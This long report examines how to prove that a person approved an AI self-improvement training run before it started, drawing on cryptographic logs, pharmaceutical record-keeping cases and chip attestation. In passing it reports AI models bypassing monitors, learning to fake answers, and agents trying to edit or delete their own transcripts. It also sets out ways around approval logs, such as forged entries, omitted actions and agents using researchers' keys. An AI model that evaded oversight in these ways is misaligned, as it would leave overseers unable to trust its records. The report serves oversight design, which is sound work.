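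Eight cases are too few for meaningful percentages, and they include only lapses that someone discovered and disclosed, so they cannot show how often approvals fail. The number of undisclosed incidents may be very large. Mother Jones, citing Axios, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic are looking into tens of thousands of incidents in which models bypassed monitors or guardrails. Most are not public, and nobody is known to have suffered tangible harm from them. Many may be trivial, and they come from testing meant to provoke such behaviour, so it would be wrong to add them to the 80.

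Six of the eight cases concern OpenAI. Kokotajlo told The New York Times that OpenAI seemed to have had very bad security and sloppy training practices, though he thought other companies were not much better. OpenAI may also account for more cases because more of its staff have talked to reporters and more investigators have looked at it. We can't separate these two explanations with this sample. None of the cases is from a Chinese laboratory, but a foreign government can't infer from this how well approvals work there.

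The cases are also skewed toward lapses that people outside the company can notice, such as an attack or a chatbot that brings up South Africa in unrelated conversations. If someone carelessly approved run 417, the model might get slightly better at programming and slightly more inclined to fake its answers, and nobody outside the company would see anything wrong for months, if ever. None of the eight cases shows a person approving an AI-proposed change without reading it, but that is probably because such a lapse is so hard to see, not because it is rare.

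The fastest routes to discovery may also become less useful. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports, citing staff at both companies, that people there were debating whether to stop releasing future frontier models and keep them for internal use. If they did, users could not notice odd behaviour in those models. A victim could still notice an attack, as Hugging Face did, but otherwise discovery would depend on the company's own monitoring and its staff. NPR reports that California accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

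## Can a log prove that approval came before the step?

The entry for run 417 puts the approval at 14:02 and the start at 14:10, but both times come from clocks the company controls. If the researcher actually signed at 15:00, an administrator could have changed the entry to 14:02 in a few seconds, and nothing in the file would look wrong. Cryptographers have known how to expose this kind of backdating since 1991. Their methods can firmly establish the order of two events, as long as someone outside the company holds part of the evidence.

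### What a training run leaves behind

Run 417 produces at least five kinds of record even if nobody plans for an audit.

| Record | What it holds | Where its time comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration file | The settings: reward, starting checkpoint, tasks, number of chips | The computer's own clock, which an administrator can reset |
| Code version | The exact code, identified by a hash that also covers the previous version | A date supplied by the programmer's machine; the order of versions is harder to fake |
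| Job-scheduler entry | Account, start, end and chips used | The company's scheduler, or the cloud provider's if the company rents its chips |
| Metrics | Scores and error rates, minute by minute | The company's server, or an outside tracking service if it uses one |
| Checkpoints | The weights at intervals during the run | The computer's clock; the weights themselves carry no date |

The company can easily set any of these times, except those recorded by another firm, such as on a cloud provider's bill. A company that trains in its own data centre may have no such outside records.

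Checkpoints are still useful because they are hard to fake. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) calls a run's settings, data and series of saved weights a "training transcript". An outsider can test a transcript by repeating parts of the training. In the protocol in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), the verifier retrains randomly chosen segments and checks that the resulting weights fall within a small tolerance of the declared ones. Repeating one hour of run 417 would take 4,000 chip-hours, about 0.7 per cent of the job. The method suits training on a fixed sequence of data better than reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its own data. For run 417, the company would also have to save the model's attempts at each task.

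Companies are unlikely to hand their data and weights to a verifier, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes rerunning the segments in a data centre that both sides trust. A transcript that passes is good evidence of what run 417 did, but it doesn't show that approval came first, because a company could produce an equally good transcript for a run that started a day before anyone approved it.

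### Signatures, hash chains and Merkle trees

A digital signature ties an approval to a key and an exact text. The researcher keeps a secret number, called the private key, and publishes a matching public key. Software combines the private key with the hash of the approved file to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the file, and changing one digit of the reward would make the check fail. But the approval time is part of the text the researcher signs, so a researcher who signs at 15:00 can type 14:02 and the signature will still be valid.

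A hash chain fixes the order of entries in a log. For each entry i, the software computes

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

where H is a hash function and h(i−1) is the hash stored with the previous entry. A common choice for H is SHA-256, which turns any input into 256 bits. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that give the same result. Suppose the approval of run 417 is entry 5,000 and the start of the job is entry 5,001. Anyone who alters the approval changes h(5,000), which then no longer matches the value that went into h(5,001), and the mismatch exposes the edit.

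*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that authorizes AI agents' actions from a separate machine. The system also numbers each row, so its checker can tell a missing row from an altered one. But the paper acknowledges the main weakness of a chain, which is that someone with enough privileges can rewrite the whole log. The company has those privileges, so it could change entry 5,000, recompute every later hash in a second or so, and have a new chain that passes every check.

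Checking a chain also means working through every entry from the approval to the latest one. That is slow, and it exposes entries that the company may have good reason to keep private. A Merkle tree avoids both problems. The software hashes each entry, then repeatedly joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair until a single hash, the root, remains. To prove that a log of a million entries contains the approval of run 417, the company hands over the approval and one neighbouring hash from each level of the tree. There are 20 levels, because 2^20 is 1,048,576, so the proof is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The auditor hashes the approval, combines the result with the 20 hashes in order, and checks that the final hash equals the root. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, tested a tree of this kind on a log of 80 million events. Their prototype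 needed a 3 KB proof where a plain chain might need 800 MB.

Crosby and Wallach assume that whoever keeps the log may be dishonest. A company could keep two logs, each internally consistent, and show one to its regulator and the other to a foreign inspector. In their design, the log keeper has to sign a new root hash whenever it adds an entry and be able to prove that each later log contains the earlier one unchanged. This exposes the two logs only if the regulator and the inspector compare the root hashes they have received.

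### Publishing the latest hash

Once an outsider holds an old hash, the company can no longer rewrite what came before it without being caught. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) describes a service based on this idea. A customer sends in the hash of a document, and the service returns a signed certificate that includes details of the previous customer's request. The service cannot backdate a document, because it has already issued the certificates for the earlier time to other people. The only way left to cheat is to create a chain of false certificates longer than the most suspicious challenger would check.

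Publishing a hash in a newspaper also prevents that trick. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time stamp a digital document* (2020), a company called Surety has done this since 1995, making its chain of hashes the longest-running. Surety's *Our Technology* says the company prints a weekly summary hash in The New York Times. To backdate a document, Surety would have to alter every surviving copy of the newspaper.

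A weekly hash is far too infrequent for run 417, which lasts six days. It would show that the approval existed by the end of the week, when the run might be nearly over. Publishing more often is cheap. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system that groups log entries into batches, computes a Merkle root for each batch, chains the roots together, and writes the result to a public blockchain. With 100 entries per batch, the measured cost was $2.30 per 100,000 entries, or about a quarter of a cent per publication. Publishing once a minute for a year would therefore cost roughly $1,200. In tests on artificial workloads, the system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and forked history.

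Bindschaedler and colleagues say a commercial timestamping service may be simpler and cheaper than a blockchain if the two sides already agree on a neutral auditor. A regulator could do without either by receiving the hashes itself. A foreign state might distrust any clock that runs in the company's own country, so a public blockchain would suit it better.

*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) points out that an outside timestamp shows only that a record existed no later than the time of publication. That is enough for the approval, but to prove that the approval came first, an auditor also needs to know that the run began no earlier than that time. Timestamping the scheduler's start entry does not show this, because the company could have started the job an hour earlier and filed the entry late.

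Haber and Stornetta suggest building the timestamp into an event itself, to show that the event happened neither earlier nor later than claimed. Their example is a telephone switch that cannot process a call without information from the call before it. A training run's random seed, the number that determines the order of the tasks and other chance elements, can be used in a similar way.

### Run 417 with a better log

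With these tools, run 417 could go as follows:

1. The agent puts its proposal into a configuration file. The file identifies the reward code, the tasks and the starting checkpoint by their hashes, and it states the number of chips.
2. At 14:02 the researcher signs the hash of that file, with a note that the approval is for run 417, works once and expires at 18:00.
3. The log software adds the signed approval and sends the latest hash to an outside timestamping service, which returns a signed receipt for 14:03.
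4. At 14:10 the scheduler computes the hash of the configuration it is about to launch. It checks the signature, the receipt and whether anyone has already used the approval. If any check fails, the job does not start.
5. The training code uses the receipt as its random seed.
6. The log software records the hash of each checkpoint during the six days.

If the company had started the run at 13:00, it could not have used a receipt that did not exist until 14:03, so it would have to throw away the early work and start again. If the researcher takes until 15:00 to decide, the run starts later. An auditor can confirm the seed months later by repeating an hour of training from near the beginning of the run.

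The log should also include the hash of the starting checkpoint, so that the auditor can look for an earlier logged run that produced the same checkpoint. Otherwise, the company could train the model on the new reward for a day, save the result, and present it as an ordinary starting point for run 417.

### Ways around the log

Even this log cannot detect a job that never reached it. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, added a hash chain to the harness of a coding agent called aider. The harness is the software that runs the agent and records what it does. They then made the harness write false records, of which 14 left out a reply from the model and 14 contained an invented sentence. The chain passed verification on all 28. Another harness, running as released, accidentally left some of the model's actions out of its records in 19 of 28 runs.

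*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that leaving an action out of a log changes neither the signed entries nor the published hash, so both still pass. In experiments by Dai and colleagues, it helped to have separate software keep a second record outside the harness. On one set of runs, comparing the two records exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. Records of chip use could serve as the second record for training runs.

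A timestamp protects an approval only from the moment it is published. If an intruder or an executive puts a forged approval into the log at 14:02, the outside service will stamp it at 14:03 like any other. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot guarantee that new entries are true once an attacker controls the machine. Publishing more often shortens the time in which someone can alter a genuine entry, but it does not stop someone from logging a false one. Brömme describes a worse case, in which a compromised logging system hides what happened and publishes the hash of a harmless substitute.

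A signature shows which key was used, but not who used it. If three researchers share a key, or an agent can read it from a file on a researcher's computer, nobody can tell from the log who approved run 417. Even Zhao's proofs assume that an approval from a signed-in account came from the account's holder. Each approver needs their own key, as US rules already require for drug makers' electronic signatures, and should keep it on a separate device that an agent can't operate. Brömme also mentions threshold signatures, which take several key holders to produce. They protect against the theft of one key, but not against colleagues who lend each other their devices.

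The scheduler's check catches any edit to the configuration file, but not changes to things the file refers to. If the file calls for the "latest" reward code, an agent can rewrite that code at 14:05, after approval, without changing the file's hash. The configuration therefore has to identify everything it refers to by hash. Someone could also stop the job on the third day and restart it from a checkpoint with a different reward. The scheduler should treat that as a new run that needs its own approval.

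A chat message saying "go ahead" would not be enough to prove approval. Zhao describes an invented firm that claims a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's chat window recorded a yes from the user, but the firm's authorization server held no approval for that recipient and attachment. If the server's log is complete, Zhao treats this as a violation, because the chat window recorded only a click and the agent's own software wrote that record.

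The researcher could sign an approval for "any change to the reward on this project until December", and every later run would match it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a format in which each record includes the approval's identifier and the number of times the system has acted on it. With those records, an auditor could quickly find an approval that had launched 300 runs. Zhao defends approving actions in batches, because asking about every action may encourage people to agree automatically. That seems right when the batch's contents are specified. If the researcher signs a list of twelve reward variants, each with its hash, an auditor can see exactly what they approved.

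An agent with write access to the log could alter any entry whose hash the company has not yet sent out. According to Brömme, the independent investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face documented agents trying to fake, edit or delete parts of their own transcripts. The log therefore needs to run on a machine the agents cannot reach, and it should send out each hash immediately.

Companies may be tempted to disable unalterable logs to improve performance. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* gives this as an example of a design choice that makes a self-improving system ungovernable. It argues that directors who never ask about such choices may be liable under Delaware law, but acknowledges that no court has yet extended liability this far.

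### Falsifiable release gates

Soni (2026) built several of these ideas into Antahkarana, an open system for running AI agents, described in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*. Each action an agent proposes goes to a "control ring", which assesses its risk and allows or blocks it. If the ring allows the action, it issues a single-use token that expires and is valid only for that action. The part of the system that acts on the outside world accepts no action without a matching token. A hash-chained log records every decision, whether a person or a model made it.

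Soni first tested a simplified model of this logic. A program checked all 291 states the model can reach and found none in which an action got through without a valid token. Soni then broke the model in three ways to test whether the program could detect a failure, and it found a violation each time. The model also accepted a million artificial records of legal behaviour and rejected one record of a bypass. In a separate test with a real 7-billion-parameter model, 432 attempts to trick the agent with planted instructions produced no real action. The full suite grew from 122 tests to 563 over successive releases, and the latest version passes them all.

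This is decent evidence that the design is coherent, but the scale is small. The 291 states cover the coordination logic but not the learned component that scores risk. For comparison, Anthropic's internal monitor made more than a billion decisions in August 2026. Soni wrote the system and the tests, and calls the results "self-graded". The tokens use a method called HMAC, which creates and checks them with the same secret key, so an outside inspector who could check tokens could also forge them. Public-key signatures, like the researcher's in run 417, avoid this problem.

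The system also differs from the Beijing rule in who gives approval. A person has to approve any change that loosens the system's safety policy, while changes that tighten it can take effect automatically. For changes that make the system more capable, an automatic gate checks five conditions, such as a verified gain in accuracy and the ability to undo the change, but none of them is a person's signature. In Soni's demonstration, a small model went from 20 to 70 per cent accuracy by adopting a strategy it had proposed itself. Even if the log of such a change showed an approval that was properly bound and came before the change, the company would still have broken the Beijing rule because no person gave that approval.

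### What a perfect log would settle

A perfect log with outside timestamps and receipts used as seeds would fully prove only one of the four parts of the company's claim. It would prove that approval came before the step for every run in the log. It would largely show that a named person approved each step, though this also depends on how well people guard their keys. It would not show that the list is complete.

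The log also would not show that the approval was substantive, although it would help a little. The signed hash identifies exactly what the researcher was given to approve, so they could not later claim to have approved something else. The log could also record when the proposal arrived. A one-minute gap between arrival and signature would be a bad sign, but a two-day gap would not prove careful review, since the file may have sat unopened. Zhao lists what the approver understood among the things that cannot be verified even when every record is available.

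If the scheduler's record contains even one self-improvement run that has no approval in a complete approval log, the company's claim for the whole quarter is false. Matching approvals alone, however many, would not prove the claim true.

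## What do drug makers' record rules teach?

Medicines regulators have judged approvals by their records for decades, mostly without hash chains or outside timestamps. An inspector may spend a week at a factory that makes drugs all year, so regulators see very few batches in production. Testing the finished product only partly makes up for this, because most tests destroy the tablet and a clean sample is weak evidence about the untested ones. Inspectors therefore rely on the maker's own account of how it made each batch. The Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), through which national inspectorates coordinate, acknowledges in *Good Practices for Data Management and Integrity in Regulated GMP/GDP Environments* (2021) that an inspection is only as good as the evidence the company supplies.

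Under US law, a drug counts as "adulterated" if the methods or controls used to make it fall short of current good manufacturing practice, as Corporate Crime Reporter explains in *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty*. The regulator doesn't have to prove that any tablet was harmful. An AI approval rule could work the same way. Starting run 417 before anyone approved it would then be a breach whether or not the model learned to fake answers, so the regulator wouldn't have to argue that the model had done so, an argument it could easily lose.

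### A Part 11 signature on run 417

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts electronic records and signatures in place of paper if they meet Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which dates from 1997. Other rules, mainly Parts 210 and 211, determine which records a drug maker needs and who must approve them. Part 11, set out in eCFR's *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), covers what makes an electronic record trustworthy.

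Section 11.10(e) requires a secure, computer-generated audit trail that records when an operator creates, changes or deletes a record. A change must not hide the earlier value. Section 11.10(f) calls for system checks that enforce the order of steps where appropriate, as the scheduler does in the improved version of run 417. Section 11.50 requires a signed record to show who signed, when, and what the signature means. Under section 11.70, the company must link each signature to its record so that nobody can copy it onto another record by ordinary means. Section 11.200 requires signatures that don't use biometrics to have at least two identification components, such as a user code and a password.

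A Part 11 approval of run 417 would contain:

- **Signer:** the researcher's printed name.
- **Time:** the date and 14:02.
- **Meaning:** "approval of the reward change in run 417".
- **Link:** a tie between the signature and the configuration file for run 417.
- **Sign-in:** a user code and password that belong only to that researcher.
- **Audit trail:** the time the agent created the proposal, every later edit with the old value still readable, and the signing itself.

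The stated meaning improves on the original entry, which left unclear whether the researcher had approved the new reward or only the use of the chips. But the company could still leave out the researcher's reasons and how long the proposal had been open. Part 11 does not require a hash, since an ordinary database can link a signature to a file. It also does not require a clock outside the company, though in a case described in *FDA Warning Letter Due to Inadequate Controls over Data Deletion*, employees could change the system's dates without restriction.

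Section 11.200 is also relevant to AI agents, although its drafters were thinking of colleagues. It requires companies to set up signatures so that using someone else's takes at least two people working together. An agent that finds a researcher's user code and password in a file could sign as that researcher without anyone's help. A laboratory that stored both where its agents could read them would fail this requirement even if no agent ever used them.

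Another clause makes quick signing easy by requiring all the signature components only for the first signature in a continuous session. Each later signature needs only one component. A researcher could approve forty proposals in ten minutes by entering a password forty times, and every signature would be valid.

### ALCOA+ and the European rules

Inspectors often summarise what they expect of a record as ALCOA+. The letters stand for attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate, and the plus sign adds complete, consistent, enduring and available. PIC/S lists all nine qualities in its guidance, which is not legally binding.

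"Contemporaneous" means someone made the record when the event happened. If the researcher signs at 15:00 and enters 14:02, the record is neither contemporaneous nor accurate. "Original" means the first recording survives, so a tidy copy cannot replace it. "Complete" means the record includes even the results a company would prefer to drop. If the agent tried the new reward five times that morning and reported only the best result, the proposal would be incomplete even though the reported number was genuine. All nine qualities describe the record, so a record could have them all even if the researcher who signed it understood nothing.

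The European Union's equivalent of Part 11 is Annex 11 to its manufacturing guidelines, which covers computerised systems. The current version, issued in 2011, is five pages long, and the draft revision of July 2025 is 19, according to Bioprocess Online (2025). The draft strengthens controls on audit trails, electronic signatures and security, according to the European Commission's *Stakeholders' Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*. The Commission published the draft alongside a new Annex 22 on AI, which would require makers to define each model's intended use, control changes to the model, monitor its performance and provide for human review where necessary.

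Annex 22 would cover only static, deterministic models, which don't adapt once in use and always give the same output for the same input. The draft leaves out systems that keep learning, according to *Annex 22* (2025) from cgmptrend, a blog on manufacturing practice. The drafters thus avoided the problem that the Beijing rule addresses. Many respondents asked them to judge each use by its risk rather than ban technologies such as large language models, according to GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations*. The consultation closed on 7 October 2025. Regulators had not adopted a final text by August 2026, according to the software vendor IntuitionLabs (2026).

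The FDA already applies its existing rules to drug makers' use of AI. In April 2026 it cited a drug maker for improperly relying on AI to meet its manufacturing duties, according to DLA Piper's *FDA Warning Letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026). The company remained responsible for the work it had given to the AI.

### How inspectors find false records

Inspectors mostly look for a second record of the same event, preferably one that the writer of the first did not control. The simplest check compares a reported result with the raw data behind it. At a Dabur factory in India in January 2026, an FDA investigator found that values such as pH and viscosity in the batch records did not match the laboratory's data books. The second record can also come from a production machine. At the drug maker Apollo, information in a machine's control system exposed false batch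 records, according to Citeline's *Human-Machine Interface Ratted On Apollo Workers Who Fibbed Batch Data*.

Deleted and repeated tests are another sign. *Comprehensive Data Manipulation* reports that one European manufacturer's audit trail held about 9,000 entries, of which more than 5,000 were deletions, manual adjustments to results and similar actions. Staff told inspectors that this was common. Elsewhere, analysts could save trial measurements in a folder called "Test" and delete them, and no audit trail recorded what they had removed, as quoted by Ofni Systems, a compliance software company. The equivalent in an AI laboratory is an experiment that an agent starts but leaves out of its proposal because the results are unfavorable.

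Inspectors also check whether the person named in a record was the one who made the entry. Ofni Systems' *FDA Warning Letter* quotes a case in which an investigator found one employee's login on several manufacturing steps, at a firm that lacked proper controls to ensure each login belonged to one person. An auditor could go further and compare signing times with door records, staff rotas and sign-in locations. If the researcher's badge shows that they left the building at 13:30, the approval of run 417 needs an explanation. The researcher may have been working from home, so this check is better for raising questions than for settling them.

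Often the best way to check a record is to examine the thing it describes. Dabur's records showed no bacterial colonies on any of the finished-product samples reviewed, according to the list of observations the FDA (2026) gave the factory manager. When the investigator watched staff read the plates on 12 January, several had colonies, and two had too many to count. Other plates listed as incubating were missing. At another company, a microbiologist admitted under questioning that samples recorded as collected had never been taken, according to RAPS's *FDA warns drugmakers for GMP and BIMO violations, records refusal*.

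The FDA also faulted Dabur's quality unit, which approves or rejects batches, for failing to question five years without a failed microbiological result. An unbroken run of approvals can be suspicious too, since careful reviewers are unlikely to approve everything for a whole quarter. The company might have a good explanation, such as researchers rejecting weak ideas in conversation before anyone files a proposal, and an auditor should then ask to see some of those conversations.

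Dabur also produced a false log during the inspection. The investigator asked for the usage logbook of a production line that managers said made only one kind of product. After several days the company supplied a book that looked new. The investigator found the original in the document room, and it listed several other products sold in the United States, according to FDA's *Dabur India Limited* (2026). Finding the original on site exposed the false book, which a hash chain alone would not have done.

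### Tentamus, 2025 to 2026

Tentamus India runs a laboratory in Hyderabad that tests drugs for other companies. FDA's warning letter of 3 March, *Tentamus India Private Limited* (2026), reports that an investigator who arrived on 14 August 2025 saw staff trying to remove two large garbage bags containing torn analytical records. For one study, the official file held only handwritten values, while the original data was in the bags.

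The laboratory tested a sample for microbes in August 2023 and reported too many to count. It then issued two revised reports, in September and November, that gave the same sample a passing result. It had no investigation or document explaining the change. The laboratory later told the FDA that its customer had asked it not to investigate, because the testing was "for informational purposes only". The FDA replied that a contract with a customer does not override the laboratory's legal duties.

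The investigator also found five blank maintenance forms that someone had already signed and dated 9 January 2025. On the first day of the inspection, the laboratory manager was seen signing records and backdating them more than five months, to 6 March. The FDA noted that it had cited the firm for late recording in several previous inspections.

Digital signatures and outside timestamps would have made both practices much harder. A signature on a blank form would not be valid for the completed one, and nobody could have obtained a timestamp dated March in August. But neither would have saved the data in the garbage bags, because staff can sign and timestamp a better number as easily as the original one.

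The company also withheld evidence. It first denied using certain internal audit forms, and the head of microbiology said senior management had told him not to discuss audits with the investigator. Tentamus said it had suspended the manager and that the discarded documents did not concern drugs for the United States. The FDA found this inadequate because the laboratory used the same procedures for all its work. Since the records had proved unreliable, the agency asked for interviews with current and former employees, preferably by outsiders. It also asked for yearly audits by a consultant for at least two years, and whether the firm would appoint an integrity officer to receive anonymous complaints.

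### Ranbaxy

The best-known case of false drug records involves dates recorded by Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs. Its US subsidiary pleaded guilty on 13 May 2013 to seven felonies, three for adulterated drugs and four for false statements to the FDA. The company agreed to pay $150 million in criminal penalties and $350 million to settle civil claims, according to HHS OIG's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013). The drugs came from two plants in India, at Paonta Sahib and Dewas, according to Skadden's *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement* (2013).

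Some of the false statements were about stability tests. A drug maker stores samples of a batch and tests them at intervals, such as after three, six and nine months, to show that the drug will last until its expiry date. According to GaBI Online's *Ranbaxy pays US$500 million to resolve US litigation* (2013), Ranbaxy ran some tests weeks or months after the dates it reported, and ran others on the same day instead of months apart. Each measurement may have been genuine, but three measurements made on one day cannot show how a drug changes over nine months.

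An outside timestamp would probably have helped here. If the FDA had received a hash of each result on its due date, Ranbaxy would have had to invent the result of any test it had not yet run, and it would have had no instrument file to support the number.

Dinesh Thakur, a former Ranbaxy executive, brought the case to light. *Maker of generic Lipitor pleads guilty to selling 'adulterated drugs'* (Eban, 2013) reported that the court unsealed his whistleblower lawsuit on the day of the plea. His share of the settlement was about $48.6 million, according to Bizcommunity. Even with inspections, mandatory records and a large reward for the whistleblower, the conviction came about seven years after the company sold the adulterated drugs in 2005 and 2006.

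### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The FDA's findings depend on powers that no AI regulator has yet used in this way. Companies must let the FDA inspect their records and computer systems, and delaying or refusing an inspection can by itself make a drug legally adulterated. The FDA can enforce these powers abroad because foreign factories want to sell to Americans. It blocked imports from the Dabur factory in June 2026, three days after the company began a recall. An AI model deployed inside a company may never cross a border, so a foreign government would have no shipment to block.

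Inspectors also need physical access. PIC/S advises that a remote inspection can assess how a company manages its data, but that verifying the data normally requires a visit. A foreign state that received run 417's log by email would therefore have less access than drug inspectors normally need to verify data, even if every hash matched.

Regulators can also test drugs again. The colonies on Dabur's plates contradicted its records, and anyone can buy a tablet and measure what is in it. An auditor of an AI developer can similarly repeat the agent's morning trial or retrain a segment of run 417. Either check could expose an invented result, but not whether the researcher had looked at the result before approving the change. Retesting a drug has the same limit, but drug regulators care mainly about the tablet, whereas the Beijing rule requires the approval itself.

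A bigger difference is that drug makers follow a recipe. The ingredients, steps and limits are written down in advance, and the reviewer of a batch checks whether the workers kept to them. Run 417 is a change to the recipe. Part 211 also requires the quality unit to approve production procedures and any changes to them. But a drug maker is supposed to show that its process works reliably before selling the product, while a research laboratory changes its methods constantly because it doesn't know what will work. PIC/S warns that data problems are more likely where processes are complex or inconsistent and their outcomes "open ended and subjective", which is a fair description of AI research.

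Part 211 gives a quality unit the power to reject a batch, so production staff cannot approve one alone. This part of the drug model should still transfer. In run 417, the approver may belong to the team that wants the better programming model. An outside reviewer would have less reason to approve, but would probably also know less about how a reward can go wrong.

An independent reviewer can still sign a record without reading it. In 2019 the FDA told Enprani, a South Korean company, that its quality unit had not reviewed entire batch records, including the raw data and calculations, before deciding on release (quoted in Chemjobber, 2019, *Warning Letter of the Week*). Dabur's quality unit signed records whose numbers did not match the source data. The FDA could use those mismatches to show that the unit had not checked the records properly.

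An auditor could use the same evidence to detect a careless approval of run 417. Suppose the agent claimed in its proposal that the morning trial improved the model's test score by 12 points, but the raw metrics showed a gain of 4, and the researcher signed anyway. That would be strong evidence that the researcher had not compared the two. If both showed 12, the auditor would still not know whether the researcher had opened either file.

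## Can hardware attest that a run was authorized?

The improved log for run 417 relies on a scheduler that will not start a job without a valid approval. But the scheduler is the company's own software, so an administrator could make it skip the check and still record that the job passed it. In *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, Sokolov (2026) writes of any such self-report that "the witness is also the suspect". One remedy is to move part of the check into the chips, where the manufacturer has installed a key that the company can't easily read or replace.

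### How a chip proves what it is running

Remote attestation lets one computer check what software another computer has started. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues describe the general design in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*. The machine being checked produces signed evidence about itself. A verifier compares this evidence with the expected values, and whoever must make a decision relies on the verifier's result.

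NVIDIA's H100, a chip widely used for AI, has this feature, but NVIDIA has published little about how it works. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced the process together from driver code, patents and experiments:

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into the chip and issues a certificate for it.
2. When the chip starts, a small program that nobody can alter checks the next layer of software before running it. That layer checks the one after it.
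3. The chip combines its secret with hashes of this software to make a second key, which it uses to sign reports.
4. The verifier requests a report. It holds 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware (the chip's built-in software).
5. The verifier checks that the certificates lead back to NVIDIA and that NVIDIA has not revoked them. It then compares each hash with the values NVIDIA publishes for that version.

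The verifier also sends a fresh random number, which goes into the signed report. Otherwise a company could tamper with a machine and answer with a report it had saved beforehand, as *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) explains.

A passing report shows that the chip is a genuine H100 with firmware NVIDIA approved. It does not identify the training program, the reward or the starting checkpoint, which are what the researcher approved.

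### Trusted execution environments

To cover the training program, the verifier needs a second report, from the ordinary processor beside the AI chips. Recent Intel and AMD processors can create a trusted execution environment, an area whose memory the rest of the machine cannot read. The hardware signs a hash of the software it loads there at launch. NVIDIA extends the protected area to its AI chips. A verifier checks the processor's report and the AI chip's report together on NVIDIA's Blackwell systems, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

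If the company included the training program and the configuration of run 417 in the software it launched this way, the processor's hash would cover the new reward. But the hash covers only what the hardware loaded at launch, so it misses any reward code the program fetches later. A configuration file that calls for the "latest" code leaves the same gap. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) points out that attestation proves which code the machine loaded, not that the code is correct.

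Attestation is harder for large runs. Run 417 needs 500 servers with eight AI chips each, so the verifier has to check 4,000 chip reports and at least 500 processor reports. The H100 also leaves its memory and its links to other chips unencrypted, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). Blackwell encrypts both. A company could still add a few tampered machines to an otherwise secure cluster and use them for work that leaves no record. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest that the chips in a cluster check one another's certificates before they work together.

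### Chips that need a signature to run

Attestation shows what ran, but some researchers also want to make chips unusable without permission, much as coded locks do for nuclear weapons. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) proposed firmware that disables an AI chip unless it has an unused licence from a regulator. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) divides such schemes into three parts: a signed licence, a meter that measures use, and an action that slows the chip when the licence runs out. The chip can detect a forged licence if it stores the issuer's public key in memory that nobody can modify.

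These licences would mostly permit a quantity of computing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) also describes chips that would carry out a particular training run only if one or more authorities had signed for that run. Applied to run 417, this could work as follows:

1. The company registers its approvers' public keys with the regulator, and the chips' firmware stores them.
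2. The researcher and a colleague from another team each sign the hash of the configuration. The licence names the 4,000 chips and allows 576,000 chip-hours.
3. At launch, the protected software on each server computes the hash of the configuration it has loaded. The chips run only if the hash and both signatures match.
4. The chips sign a certificate containing the hash, the two signatures and a random number from the regulator.

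The regulator would then know, without trusting the scheduler, that two registered keys had signed for the configuration that ran. It would also know that the signatures came before the run, even if the company's clocks were wrong, because the chips could not have started without them. The company would have to decide whether the chips should also require a licence for the agent's morning trial, which used only a few dozen of them.

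In most proposals, a government or regulator issues the licences, which gives it the power to stop a company's work. Baker and colleagues suggest a milder version, in which the company's own designated chips grant the licences while the verifier monitors every request. This would suit the Beijing rule, which requires human approval but doesn't require the human to be an official. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that a verifier may struggle to approve workloads without extensive access to the company's algorithms. In the milder version, the verifier would need much less access, because it would only have to confirm that named people signed.

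Nobody has built such a system for training runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists unanswered questions about the version that requires several parties to sign, including who holds the keys, how long the check delays a launch, and what happens when one signatory doesn't respond. If the chips start anyway after a timeout, silence counts as approval, but if they don't, one absent signatory can delay the laboratory's work.

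Sokolov tested a small part of the idea, the link between an approval record and a hardware report, using a program that imitates a security chip. The signed report included a fresh random number and the hash of what the agent's action had produced. It passed when everything matched and failed when Sokolov changed the measurement that stood for the model, reused an old report, or attached a forged record. The changed measurement is the most useful case for an auditor, because the approval looks valid while the hardware report shows that a different model was loaded. The experiment shows that the steps fit together, but it did not test how well a real chip would resist attack.

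### Re-running part of the run

An auditor who doubts the chips can instead retrain sampled segments between checkpoints, as with a training transcript. The method goes back to *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). If the auditor starts from the same checkpoint and uses the same data in the same order, a short segment has only one correct result, apart from rounding. Repeating all of run 417 without reusing its random choices would not help, because two honest runs that start from different random weights end with different, equally valid weights, as *SciCheck* (2026) explains.

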